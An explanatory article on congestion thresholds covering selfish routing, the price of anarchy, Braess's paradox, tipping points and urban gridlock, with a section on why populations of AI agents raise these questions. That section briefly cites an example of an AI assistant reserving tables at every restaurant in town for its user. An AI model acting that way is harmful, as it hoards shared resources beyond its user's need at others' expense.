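# Congestion thresholds in populations of self-interested autonomous agents

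## Shared resources, self-interested agents and three kinds of threshold

Congestion arises when many users draw on a resource that can serve only so many of them at a time, such as a motorway, a mobile network or a power supply. Suppose a trip on a road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. With 1,000 cars on the road, the trip takes 20 minutes. One more driver joins and also spends about 20 minutes, which she may find acceptable. But her car adds 0.6 seconds to each of the other 1,000 drivers' trips, a total of 10 minutes. She means no harm, and she can't observe this total delay from her own trip. Researchers who study congestion thresholds examine the combined effect of such choices as the load rises, and whether there is a load beyond which the road, or the population that uses it, behaves differently.

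An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a driver, the software that steers a vehicle, or an AI program that books tables for its user. A self-interested (or selfish) agent chooses based only on its own gains and losses. The term doesn't imply ill will. A navigation app that sends its user down the quickest street is selfish in this sense because its calculation leaves out the delay that this user causes everyone else.

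Capacity (C) is the most use that a resource can serve per unit of time, such as 2,000 cars an hour for one motorway lane. Demand, or load, is the amount of use that agents attempt, whether or not they get it. If 2,300 cars an hour arrive at that lane, demand is 2,300 even though no more than 2,000 get through. Demand can respond to congestion. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) point out in *Wardrop Equilibria*, a survey of the standard model of route choice, that some drivers will take the subway or cancel the trip when the roads become too slow.

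The 10 minutes that the extra driver adds to the other drivers' total travel time are an externality, a burden that one agent's choice places on others and that the agent does not bear. *Tolling the Freeway* (Krol, 2016) applies the term to drivers whose entry slows a toll-free highway. If *t*(*x*) is the trip time with *x* cars on the road, one more car adds roughly *t*(*x*) + *x*·*t*′(*x*) to the population's total travel time, where *t*′(*x*) is the extra time that each added car causes per trip. The driver bears only *t*(*x*). On the road above, the two terms are 20 and 10 minutes.

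Suppose two drivers are going to the same town. The near bridge is 10 minutes away and the far bridge is 20. Crossing either bridge takes 8 minutes for a car alone and 16 minutes each for two cars together. If both drivers take the near bridge, each needs 26 minutes. A driver who moved to the far bridge would need 28, so neither moves. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing its choice alone. The social optimum is the division with the lowest total cost. Here that is one car on each bridge, for a total of 18 + 28 = 46 minutes instead of 52. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, in this case 52/46, or about 1.13. The maximum possible ratio depends on how steeply delay rises with load.

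With thousands of drivers, no single car changes travel times noticeably, so traffic engineers treat the population as a continuum. The equilibrium for this case is the Wardrop equilibrium, named after the traffic researcher who stated it in 1952, in which all routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker. If a motorway and a country road both carry traffic to the coast, for example, both take the same time, say 40 minutes. Correa and Stier-Moses cite a proof that the Nash equilibrium of a network game approaches the Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players increases, so for large populations either can usually stand in for the other. They also describe the equilibrium as a steady state that drivers reach by repeatedly adjusting their routes, which is a further assumption that can fail.

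### Congestion games

In 1973 the American economist Robert Rosenthal described a class of games that covers roads, network links and other shared resources. Each agent picks some resources from a set, as a driver picks the stretches of road that make up a route. The delay on a resource depends only on how many agents use it, and an agent's total delay is the sum of the delays on the resources it picks.

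Rosenthal proved that every such game has a pure equilibrium, in which no agent chooses at random. *Congestion and Potential Games*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that some other games have no pure equilibrium. If one player wants to be wherever the other is, and the other wants to be alone, one of them always has a reason to move.

The proof uses a number called the potential. Each resource contributes the delay a user would meet with one user present, plus the delay with two, and so on up to the number actually present, and the potential is the sum of these contributions over all resources. When one agent changes its choice, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's own delay, because the agent counts as the last user on any resource it leaves or joins. There are finitely many arrangements, so at least one has the lowest potential, and no agent can gain by moving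 from there. If agents improve their choices one at a time, the process must end, because every improvement lowers the potential.

The two bridges show what the potential is and what it is not:

| Arrangement | Minutes for each driver | Total minutes | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the near bridge | 26 and 26 | 52 | 44 |
| One on each bridge | 18 and 28 | 46 | 46 |
| Both on the far bridge | 36 and 36 | 72 | 64 |

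Selfish moves in a congestion game lead to the lowest potential, which is in the first row, rather than the lowest total cost, which is in the second.

The guarantee assumes that a given level of crowding affects every agent equally. *Congestion games with player-specific payoff functions* drops this assumption for a simpler game in which each agent picks one option. An equilibrium still exists, and some sequence in which agents move one at a time to their best option always reaches one, but other such sequences may cycle. Simultaneous moves are a more common reason that a population may fail to reach an equilibrium. If two drivers are on one of two identical bridges and each sees that the other bridge is empty, they will both switch at once and meet again on the other bridge.

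### Overload, oscillation and tipping

"Threshold" can refer to three different events in such a system, and a population may reach one without coming near the others.

The simplest threshold is the capacity threshold, the point at which demand first exceeds what the resource can supply. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), N agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a resource, such as energy from a battery, that can supply C units per round. The capacity-to-population ratio, C/N, is the share of the population that the resource can serve at once, and the overload rate is the share of rounds in which demand exceeds capacity. Suppose that seven agents share a resource with C = 4 and that each independently requests a unit with probability one half. Average demand is 3.5, which is below capacity, but five or more agents request a unit in 23 percent of rounds. If all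 seven act on the same coin toss, average demand is unchanged but the overload rate is 50 percent. In both cases, overload does not damage the resource, and the next round starts with the same capacity.

A stability threshold depends on how agents react. In a simple example, drivers choose between two identical roads, and each car adds 0.01 minutes to the trip on its road. For every minute by which one road was faster yesterday, 5 percent of all drivers switch to it today. With 1,500 drivers split 760 to 740, the difference is 0.2 minutes, so 15 drivers switch and the split becomes 745 to 755. The imbalance has halved and soon disappears. With 2,500 drivers split 1,260 to 1,240, the difference is again 0.2 minutes, but now 25 drivers switch and the split becomes 1,235 to 1,265. The imbalance has grown by half, and it keeps growing until all the drivers take one road one day and the other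 the next.

The change comes at 2,000 drivers, or in general at 1/(*bs*), where *b* is the delay that one car adds and *s* is the share of the population that switches per minute of difference. The even split is a Wardrop equilibrium both above and below this threshold, but small disturbances die out only below it. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of a system's steady states as a parameter varies. In this simple model the damage is reversible, and the swings fade again if the number of drivers falls to 1,900. A wider road would raise the threshold because each car would add less delay. Weaker reactions to yesterday's times would also raise it, without any new road.

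A tipping point also requires congestion to make itself worse, for example by reducing capacity. Suppose a junction passes 100 cars a minute while its queue is short, but only 80 once more than 500 cars are waiting and the queue blocks the side streets. Cars arrive at 90 a minute, and on an ordinary day no queue builds up. One evening a football crowd pushes the queue to 600. Arrivals then return to 90, but the junction now passes only 80, so the queue grows by 10 cars a minute until the streets are full. The queue shrinks only if arrivals fall below 80 a minute. At any arrival rate between 80 and 100, the junction has two stable states, one clear and one jammed, and which one it is in depends on its recent history. The system shows hysteresis, meaning that it breaks down at one load and recovers only at a lower one.

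Only this last case is a tipping point in the strict sense, a threshold past which a change feeds itself and returning to the earlier load does not undo it. The distinction matters for intervention because waiting for the peak to pass ends an overload but not a self-sustaining jam. *Congestion Pricing*, a primer from the US highway administration, states that highways lose capacity when dense traffic collapses, and that removing a fraction of the vehicles at critical times would let about 10 percent more cars through. Lost capacity is the main ingredient of a tipping point, but it does not on its own prove that there are two stable states. The jam must also persist at a load that the clear road would have carried, as it does in gridlock, where queues block one another until almost nothing moves.

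Population size can drive congestion, as arrivals do at the junction. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population of AI agents that grows only while their probability of success stays above a critical value. In one version of the model, effective work first rises with the number of agents N and then falls as they get in each other's way, following *a*N·e^(−N/N₀), with its peak at N₀. The population can then grow only between a lower and an upper size. The lower size is a tipping point, below which the population dwindles. Congestion sets the upper size, and a population that overshoots it shrinks back. With N₀ = 1,500, the two sizes meet at 1,500 agents when the gain from collaboration falls to about 0.033, and below that gain no population can grow. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and this version applies only where crowding at large populations is unavoidable.

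### Why researchers now ask this of AI agents

Drivers have caused congestion for a century, but more programs now draw on shared resources while acting on someone's behalf. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, still described such systems as relatively rare. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) started from the premise that populations of AI devices already compete for finite resources.

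Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when pricing programs keep prices high. Selfish congestion belongs under conflict because each driver wants her own trip to be short. Everybody in a traffic jam wants the road to clear, but miscoordination requires identical preferences over outcomes, and Hammond and colleagues add that symmetric preferences are not enough, as when two agents want the same prize and only one can win it. Their definition of conflict is broad enough to include the exhaustion of a common resource.

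This placement matters because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to lessen as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same of conflict, which greater capability may even worsen, because a more capable agent may just be better at pursuing its own interests. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. They also list communication networks, web services and roads among the common resources that companies' agents may soon use or manage, and warn that without governance these could be depleted or become inaccessible to all but a few powerful actors.

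Congestion does not fit this taxonomy perfectly. The taxonomy defines conflict as an outcome that could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone worse off, and the two drivers on the near bridge do not quite meet that test. Sending one of them over the far bridge saves 6 minutes in total but adds 2 minutes to that driver's trip. Both gain only if they take turns, averaging 23 minutes each instead of 26. Under the price of anarchy, the 6 minutes count as waste either way. Hammond and colleagues' evidence on shared resources also tends to concern stocks that run out, such as fish in a lake, whereas a road or a server is available again as soon as its users leave.

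Two of the taxonomy's risk factors bear directly on thresholds. One is network effects, which arise from the way agents are connected. These include homogeneity, in which a few underlying models may come to power many agents, whose failures would then be correlated. The seven agents with a single coin are an example. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents given the same input respond with the same probabilities. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that a shared warning could crowd such agents onto one of two roads.

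The other factor is destabilising dynamics, under which Hammond and colleagues list feedback loops, cycles, chaos and phase transitions. They define a phase transition as an abrupt change in a system's overall behaviour after a small external change, such as the arrival of new agents. Formally, they identify it with a bifurcation. This includes the onset of oscillation on the two roads as well as the disappearance of a stable state, so not every phase transition in their sense is a tipping point in the strict sense. Their worked example comes from learning theory, where a change in how much agents experiment alters the number and stability of a game's equilibria. They do not apply the idea to a crowded resource or estimate how many agents one could support. They do mention congestion when they suggest that regulators might limit the number of interacting agents through technical restrictions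 or "methods akin to congestion pricing".

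## How much selfish choice of route and entry wastes as demand grows

In 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case of wasteful route choice. Two roads join the same two towns. The ring road is so wide that a trip always takes 1 hour. The direct road is narrow, and a trip on it takes *x* hours when *x* thousand drivers use it. Demand, *d*, is the total number of drivers in thousands.

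When *d* is at most 1, all drivers choose the direct road because it never takes longer than the ring road, and their total travel time is *d*². When *d* exceeds 1, the direct road fills to 1,000 drivers, at which point it takes an hour, the same as the ring road, and the remaining drivers take the ring road. Every trip then takes an hour, so the total travel time is *d*.

A planner minimizing total travel time would also count the externality, which on the direct road is another *x* hours. One more driver there adds 2*x* hours to the population's total, compared with 1 hour on the ring road, so the planner would stop adding drivers to the direct road at *x* = 1/2. Up to *d* = 1/2, selfish drivers and the planner choose the same routes. Above that, the lowest possible total is *d* − 1/4, and the price of anarchy is *d*²/(*d* − 1/4) up to *d* = 1 and *d*/(*d* − 1/4) for larger *d*.

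| Drivers | Total hours, selfish | Total hours, optimal | Hours wasted | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 1 |
| 750 | 562.5 | 500 | 62.5 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 1.33 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,750 | 250 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,750 | 250 | 1.03 |

When all 1,000 drivers take the direct road, the trip takes an hour, the same as on the ring road. If half of them took the ring road instead, their trip would still take an hour, but the other half would arrive in 30 minutes.

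The ratio peaks at 1,000 drivers because the waste stops growing there. Between 500 and 1,000 drivers, each newcomer takes the direct road when the ring road would be better for the population. Beyond 1,000, each newcomer takes the ring road, as the planner would choose. The waste stays at 250 hours while total travel time keeps rising, so the ratio falls.

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, give a more general explanation for roads whose delay is *ax* + *b*, where *x* is the flow and *b* is the time on an empty road. Selfish drivers end up with the flows that minimise the sum of ½*ax*² + *bx* over all roads, Rosenthal's potential for a continuum of drivers. A planner minimises the sum of *ax*² + *bx*. In light traffic the *bx* terms dominate both sums, so both lead to the same flows. In very heavy traffic the squared terms dominate, and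 the flows agree again because one sum is then twice the other. The selfish and planned flows differ most when *ax* is about as large as *b*, so that crowding roughly doubles the time of a trip. Youn and colleagues tested this on four kinds of artificial network with 100 junctions each. From this rule they expected the waste to peak at a flow somewhat above 25, and they found the peak between 30 and 60.

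### Worst cases and the level of demand

In 2002 the computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that Pigou's 4/3 is the highest price of anarchy any network can have if delay rises linearly with load. Steeper delays allow more waste. If the highest power of the load in any road's delay is *p*, the bound is 1/(1 − *p*(*p* + 1)^(−(*p*+1)/*p*)), which is 1.33 for *p* = 1, 1.63 for *p* = 2, 2.15 for *p* = 4 and about 3.5 for *p* = 10. This formula is from Roughgarden's later work, as cited in *Mechanisms that Govern how the Price of Anarchy varies with Travel Demand* (O'Hare, Connors and Watling, 2016). The bound for *p* = 4 matters most in practice because traffic engineers commonly use a fourth-power delay formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads.

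Pigou's two roads are enough to reach each of these bounds. Suppose the direct road takes *x*⁴ hours instead of *x*. With 1,000 drivers, everyone still takes it and spends an hour. But if 331 of them took the other road, the trip for the remaining 669 would drop to 12 minutes, and total travel time would fall from 1,000 hours to 465. *Bottleneck Links, Variable Demand, and the Tragedy of the Commons* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2011) explains that no larger network can do worse than two such roads with delays from the same class, so the limit depends on how steeply delays rise with traffic and not on the size of the network.

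These bounds cover all networks and all levels of demand, and at any given demand some network reaches 4/3. But a city has only one network, and its demand may be far from the worst level. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) proved in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* that if delays are polynomials in the load and traffic grows in the same proportion everywhere, the price of anarchy of any network tends to 1 both as demand shrinks and as it grows.

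How quickly the ratio approaches 1 depends on the roads' delay functions. For two roads with delays *x* and *x*⁴, the excess over 1 eventually shrinks in proportion to demand to the power −3/4, so halving it takes about 2.5 times the demand. With delays *x*³ and *x*⁴, the power is −1/4, so halving the excess takes 16 times the demand.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also found exceptions. They constructed three parallel roads whose delays all grow roughly like the same power of the load, but two of the delay curves have slow waves that recur at every scale. Selfish choice on these roads is wasteful at every level of demand. That example is artificial, but another could plausibly arise in a city. One group of drivers has Pigou's two roads, and a second group has a separate road with no delay. If only the second group grows and the first stays at *d* = 1, total demand can increase without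 limit while the price of anarchy remains 4/3. A city's total traffic may therefore be a poor guide to waste in one corridor.

The curve can be jagged between the two extremes. For linear delays and a single origin and destination, Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019) proved in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* that the ratio can peak only at a demand where the set of quickest routes changes. In Pigou's example it peaks at *d* = 1, where the ring road becomes as quick as the direct one. They also found that the optimal flows at any demand are half the equilibrium flows at twice that demand, which is why the planner starts to use the ring road at *d* = 1/2.

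A network can have many such points. In one of their examples, which has five routes, the price of anarchy rises to 1.14 at demand 1, returns to exactly 1 at demand 2, rises to 1.26 at demand 4 and is back at 1 from demand 14. For steeper delays, the rule about peaks fails even on two roads. If a road carrying traffic *x* has delay *x* and the other has delay 1 + *x*² for its own traffic *x*, selfish and optimal use coincide at demand 3. The price of anarchy then rises and falls again, although no route comes into or goes out of use.

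None of these peaks involves a jump. *Sensitivity of Wardrop Equilibria* (Takalloo and Kwon, 2020) shows that if demand grows by a factor of 1 + *ε*, the price of anarchy grows by a factor of at most (1 + *ε*)^*p*. With fourth-power delays (*p* = 4), 1 percent more traffic can raise it by no more than about 4 percent.

### Estimates for real cities

Youn and colleagues computed the curve for the main roads of three cities. Their map of Boston had 88 junctions and 246 one-way road segments, with lengths and lanes from Google Maps and delays that rise with the tenth power of the load. They sent all the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The ratio of travel time under selfish routing to travel time under optimal routing peaked at about 1.30, at 10,000 vehicles an hour. It reached 1.24 for one pair of places in London and 1.28 for one pair in New York. At a ratio of 1.30, drivers spend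 30 percent more time than necessary, so optimal routing would save 23 percent of their travel time.

The theoretical bound for such steep delays is about 3.5, so even the worst demand in Boston produced only a small part of the waste that the bound permits. O'Hare and colleagues reexamined the three curves, which all have a flat stretch at 1, a middle region with peaks and a long decline. They trace this shape to four kinds of event, in which a route joins or leaves either the set that selfish drivers find quickest or the set that a planner would use. Pigou's example contains two of these events. Waste begins when the planner first uses the ring road, at *d* = 1/2, and the ratio starts to fall when selfish drivers first use it, at *d* = 1.

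Youn and colleagues' figures are maxima for traffic between two points. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues studied 528 pairs of origins and destinations in Sioux Falls, a city in South Dakota whose road network is a standard test case. Selfish routing wasted nothing up to about 37,000 trips an hour. At the median demand, about 360,000 trips an hour, the ratio was 1.005 and already falling as demand grew. But this ratio only compares selfish routing with the best routing of the same trips, which may also be slow. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues conclude that in heavy traffic selfish routing is not the real cause of delay, and that tolls or rerouting schemes aimed at the optimal flows would gain little.

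Unlike those studies, which calculated what drivers would do, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) used data on actual trips, from an experiment in which over 50,000 Singapore students wore location sensors for a week. The researchers divided the recorded duration of the students' morning trips by the duration of the best trips that Google Directions offered, once for light traffic and once for heavy traffic. The ratio was between 1.11 and 1.22 overall. For public transport it was about 1, and for cars it was 1.40 against heavy-traffic times and 1.94 against light-traffic times.

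This ratio differs from the price of anarchy in the models. Its denominator uses the best trip for each student separately, whereas a planner would have to slow some drivers down to help others. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues therefore treat 1.11 to 1.22 as an overestimate of the price of anarchy. The recorded times also include waste unrelated to the externality, such as the time lost when a parent doesn't know of a quicker street. Monnot and colleagues compared students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time by the same means. Excluding the most extreme 5 percent, the other students in each group took about 6 minutes longer on average than the fastest. At a perfect equilibrium, everyone in a group would have taken about the same time.

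The choice of bound makes a large practical difference. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), a later version of the Singapore study, estimates that a rise in the price of anarchy from 4/3 to 2.151 would waste about 730,000 more working hours a day in the city. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) adds that a ratio of 2 would mean the average commuter could travel twice as fast, which is hard to reconcile with measured traffic.

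### Braess's paradox and its window of demand

In Pigou's example, drivers make poor use of existing roads. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every trip longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes *x*/100 minutes when *x* cars use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, 2,000 per route, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

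Now the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver at A can reach End in at most 40 minutes by way of B, so she no longer takes the 45-minute road. For the same reason, nobody drives from Start straight to B. All 4,000 drivers use both narrow roads, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to her old route would need 85 minutes.

The link does no harm if few drivers use it. A planner would send 500 of the 4,000 drivers across it and divide the rest between the old routes. The average trip would then take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link opened.

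With other numbers of drivers the same link has other effects:

| Drivers | Minutes without the link | Minutes with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 95 |

Without the link, a trip with *N* drivers takes *N*/200 + 45 minutes. With it, everyone takes both narrow roads when there are up to 4,500 drivers, because each narrow road then takes no more than 45 minutes. The trip takes *N*/50 minutes, which is longer than without the link once *N* passes 3,000. From 4,500 to 9,000 drivers, enough drivers return to the old routes to keep each narrow road at 45 minutes, so the trip takes 90 minutes. At 9,000, no one uses the link. The link therefore lengthens the trip only between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. The effect is greatest at 4,500, where the trip takes 4/3 as long as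 without the link, the same ratio as at Pigou's peak.

In *Braess' paradox*, Pas and Principio (1997) proved that such a window exists in the network that Braess used. With Braess's own numbers, which differ from those above, the paradox occurs for demand between about 2.6 and 8.9. According to *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (Moreira and Zverovich, 2026), the 1997 proof requires the roads to come in two identical pairs, as they do here, and Zverovich and Avineri removed that restriction in 2015.

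Nagurney, in *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases*, proved that in any network with linear delays where the paradox occurs, some increase in demand always leaves the new route empty, assuming that every route carries traffic at the outset. In Braess's original example, the new road raises travel time from 83 to 92 at a demand of 6, and drivers stop using it when demand reaches 8 8/9. *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand* (2023) proves that any set of routes that does harm at one level of demand must have shortened trips at some lower level.

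The same work shows, however, that a route may go out of use and become valuable again as demand grows further. In Cominetti and colleagues' example, one of the five routes goes out of use at demand 2 and returns at demand 8. A planner who closes a street because it is harmful at one level of traffic may therefore regret the closure when demand changes.

The window also appears when simulated vehicles move through a network over time. In *The Braess Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (2022), a shortcut helped at low demand but raised average travel time by 8.6 to 21 percent at high demand. The demand at which the shortcut began to hurt was higher where the roads were longer.

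Researchers disagree about how often real roads meet the conditions for Braess's paradox. *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* proves that the paradox can occur only if the network contains Braess's pattern of two routes with a cross-link. Moreira and Zverovich add that the two roads leading to and from the link must together be more sensitive to traffic than the two roads it bypasses, and that the new route must be quick enough when empty. When Zverovich (2018) drew the delays in Braess's network at random, the typical probability of the paradox was no more than 10 percent. The probability was generally very low when Moreira and Zverovich sorted roads into classes such as motorways and local streets. The transport consultancy Veitch Lister objects that Braess made some roads ten times as sensitive to traffic as others, when a factor of two or three would be realistic, and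 says the paradox occurs only within a very narrow range.

By contrast, Moreira and Zverovich cite a proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that large random networks very probably contain roads whose removal would help at some level of demand. The two findings are compatible, because a large network has many places where the pattern can occur and the proof needs only one suitable level of demand. Youn and colleagues also chose the demand, setting it in Boston at the peak of the price of anarchy, and then modelled closing one street at a time. Six of the 246 closures shortened the average trip. They found seven such streets in London and twelve in New York, again for traffic between two points. Evidence from actual closures is thinner. The best-known case is Stuttgart, where new roads in the centre did not bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street to traffic.

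### The choice to travel at all

Suppose drivers no longer have to make the trip and can stay at home instead. A trip is worth *v* minutes of travel to each driver and takes *n*/*K* minutes when *n* people go, where *K* measures the size of the road. People keep joining as long as the trip takes less time than it is worth, so entry stops at *n* = *vK*. With *v* = 30 and *K* = 100, 3,000 people each spend 30 minutes on a trip worth 30 minutes to them, so nobody gains anything from the road.

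The total gain is *n*(*v* − *n*/*K*), which is highest at half that number, *n* = *vK*/2. With 1,500 users, the trip takes 15 minutes and each user gains 15, for a total of 22,500 minutes. If only 1,500 people live nearby, free entry is harmless. With 2,250 residents, all of them still travel, but the total gain is a quarter lower, and with 3,000 it is zero. Any further residents stay at home, so the gain remains zero. Doubling the size of the road would not help under free entry, because it would attract 6,000 users, who would again spend 30 minutes each.

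Cole and colleagues give a starker version in which delay rises very steeply. A trip is worth 1, minus a delay of *x*^*p* when a share *x* of the population travels. Everybody travels, so the delay reaches 1 and the net benefit is zero. With *p* = 10, keeping a fifth of the population at home would reduce the delay to 0.11 and leave the other four fifths with most of the value of their trips.

These losses sound far worse than a price of anarchy of 4/3 largely because they are measured differently. Staying at home is an alternative with a fixed cost, like Pigou's ring road, and here that cost is the lost value of the trip. Cole and colleagues add this lost value to the time spent on the road. By their measure, free entry costs 3,000 residents a total of 90,000 minutes and the best arrangement costs them 67,500, a ratio of exactly 4/3. They prove that this ratio never exceeds the bounds for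 fixed demand. With 30,000 residents the ratio is only 1.03, even though free entry still eliminates the entire benefit of the road. A price of anarchy close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a crowded resource benefits its users.

The loss is complete only when everyone values the trip equally. If values differ, entry stops when the user who values the trip least breaks even, and the other users still gain. *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand* (Levinson, 2026) applies demand with differing values to Braess's original network. In its main example, adding the new link raised travel time from 70.14 to 80.00 and reduced demand from 3.66 to 3.33. These figures imply that travellers' total gain fell by about 17 percent. The link raised travel time in 97 of the 143 combinations of demand settings tested and attracted more traffic in the other 46.

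### Waste without collapse

The models contain thresholds, such as 500 and 1,000 drivers on Pigou's roads or 3,000 and 9,000 on Braess's, where drivers change routes or a new road goes from helping drivers to hindering them. But none is a tipping point in the strict sense. Cominetti and colleagues show that, for a single origin and destination, the equilibrium travel time changes continuously with demand and never falls as demand rises. It depends only on current demand, so if the number of drivers on Braess's network rises from 3,000 to 4,500 and then falls back, the trip again takes 60 minutes. This assumes that drivers settle into the equilibrium, which learning agents may fail to do.

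More importantly, all these models assume that a crowded road is slow but still serves everyone who enters. The delay formula that Youn and colleagues used for Boston includes a capacity but lets traffic exceed it. At twice the capacity, a trip takes about 206 times as long as on an empty road, yet the road still carries twice its capacity every hour. Yang and Bell came closer to a real limit in 1998 by giving each road a fixed maximum flow. They found that a new link can reduce the maximum traffic the whole network can carry at equilibrium. But in their model, each road's maximum stays the same however many cars are waiting. Selfish choice in these models can use up all the benefit of a resource, but it can't cause a collapse, because that requires throughput to fall under overload, as it does on real motorways.

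## How overload destroys road capacity and ends in gridlock

Traffic density is the number of cars per kilometre of road, and flow is the number that pass a fixed point per hour. Flow equals density times speed. If each kilometre holds 20 cars and all of them travel at 40 km/h, 800 cars pass the point every hour.

Drivers slow down as the gaps between cars shrink, so extra density raises flow only up to a point. In 1935 the American engineer Bruce Greenshields proposed the simplest version of this relation, a straight line along which speed falls from *v* on an empty road to zero at the jam density *J*, where cars stand bumper to bumper. Flow at density *k* is then *kv*(1 − *k*/*J*). It peaks at half the jam density, and the peak value, *vJ*/4, is the road's capacity. Traffic engineers call the curve of flow against density the fundamental diagram. For a street with *v* = 50 km/h and *J*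 = 140 cars per kilometre, it has these values:

| Cars per km | Speed (km/h) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 | 857 |
| 70 | 25 | 1,750 |
| 120 | 7 | 857 |
| 140 | 0 | 0 |

The street carries the same flow at 20 and at 120 cars per kilometre, but driving a kilometre takes 1.4 minutes at the lower density and 8.4 at the higher. The delay formulas used to compute the price of anarchy assign a single travel time to each flow, so they leave out the slower state. Economists call this state, in which an extra car reduces the flow, hypercongestion, a term from William Vickrey.

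On motorways, overload causes only a limited loss of capacity. Arnott's lecture *Modeling Downtown Traffic Congestion* (2018) summarises road-sensor findings since the 1980s. As density rises, speed falls only slowly until the road reaches capacity. Free-flowing traffic then becomes unstable, and even a minor incident can turn it into a queue behind a bottleneck, with flow about 15 percent lower. A lane that carried 2,000 cars an hour would then carry 1,700. That can be enough to make a queue persist after the peak, but the traffic still moves. In city centres, flow can drop much further.

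### From one street to a district

For decades, models of whole cities had no falling branch. Geroliminis and Daganzo (2008) report in *Existence of urban-scale macroscopic fundamental diagrams* that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s fitted curves on which speed declined as flow rose, which makes sense only in light traffic. Geroliminis and Daganzo looked for a peak in a month of data from central Yokohama, an area of about 10 square kilometres. Five hundred fixed detectors counted passing vehicles and measured occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is over the detector.

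At any single detector, the same occupancy could go with very different flows. When the researchers averaged over all the detectors, the points fell close to a single curve. Flow was highest at an average occupancy of 0.3, when traffic moved at 13 km/h. The curve was the same on a weekday and a weekend day, although people made different trips. At about 5 p.m. on the weekday, occupancy was at its highest and flow was below its maximum, so the district was past the peak of the curve. It did not pass the peak at the busiest time of the weekend day. This relation between a district's average density and average flow is called its macroscopic fundamental diagram.

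The detectors stood about 100 metres before major junctions, so their readings might not have represented the other streets. Geroliminis and Daganzo therefore added GPS data from 140 taxis, keeping only trips with a passenger, which they inferred from signs such as hazard lights and parking brakes. The taxi data gave a similar curve for the whole district. The number of vehicles finishing a trip or leaving the district rose and fell in proportion to the total distance driven, at about one vehicle per 2.3 km throughout the day. Outflow therefore rises, peaks and then falls as accumulation, the number of vehicles inside the district, increases, just as flow does with density.

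Yokohama's streets never came near a standstill, but a simulated network did. In *Increasing mobility in cities by controlling overcrowding*, Geroliminis (2007) simulated downtown San Francisco with more than 100 junctions and scaled-up demand. Traffic moved at about 25 km/h with 950 vehicles in the network, 17 km/h with 2,100 and 7 km/h with 5,300. Output peaked when the network held about 3,200 vehicles, whatever the pattern of trips, and was close to zero at 8,900. From there, traffic did not easily recover even when demand fell significantly.

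### The tipping point in the accumulation model

A simple equation explains why recovery is hard. Daganzo (2007), in *Urban gridlock*, models a district as a reservoir that vehicles enter and leave. He had worked out the mechanism in a working paper, *Improving City Mobility through Gridlock Control* (2005). If *n* is the accumulation, *f* the inflow and *G*(*n*) the outflow, then

d*n*/d*t* = *f* − *G*(*n*).

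Accumulation is steady when outflow equals inflow. Because *G* rises and then falls, this happens at two accumulations for any inflow below the maximum outflow, *G*max. On the rising side, a few extra vehicles increase the outflow, and the accumulation returns to where it was. On the falling side, a few extra vehicles reduce the outflow, so more vehicles accumulate and reduce it further. If the accumulation is instead slightly below this upper steady state, outflow exceeds inflow and the district starts to clear. Daganzo calls the whole falling range gridlock, which is broader than the word's usual meaning.

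Suppose the outflow curve has the shape of Greenshields' diagram. If *x* is the accumulation as a share of the jam accumulation, then *G* = 4*G*max·*x*(1 − *x*). Setting this equal to *f* gives the two steady states:

*x* = ½(1 ± √(1 − *f*/*G*max)).

When inflow is 75 percent of *G*max, the square root is 0.5. The district has a stable state at *x* = 0.25 and an unstable one at *x* = 0.75, which is the tipping point. For a district that jams completely at 10,000 vehicles and can release at most 200 a minute, the formula gives:

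| Inflow per minute | Stable accumulation | Tipping point | Surge needed to tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,460 | 8,540 | 7,070 |
| 150 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| 180 | 3,420 | 6,580 | 3,160 |
| 198 | 4,500 | 5,500 | 1,000 |

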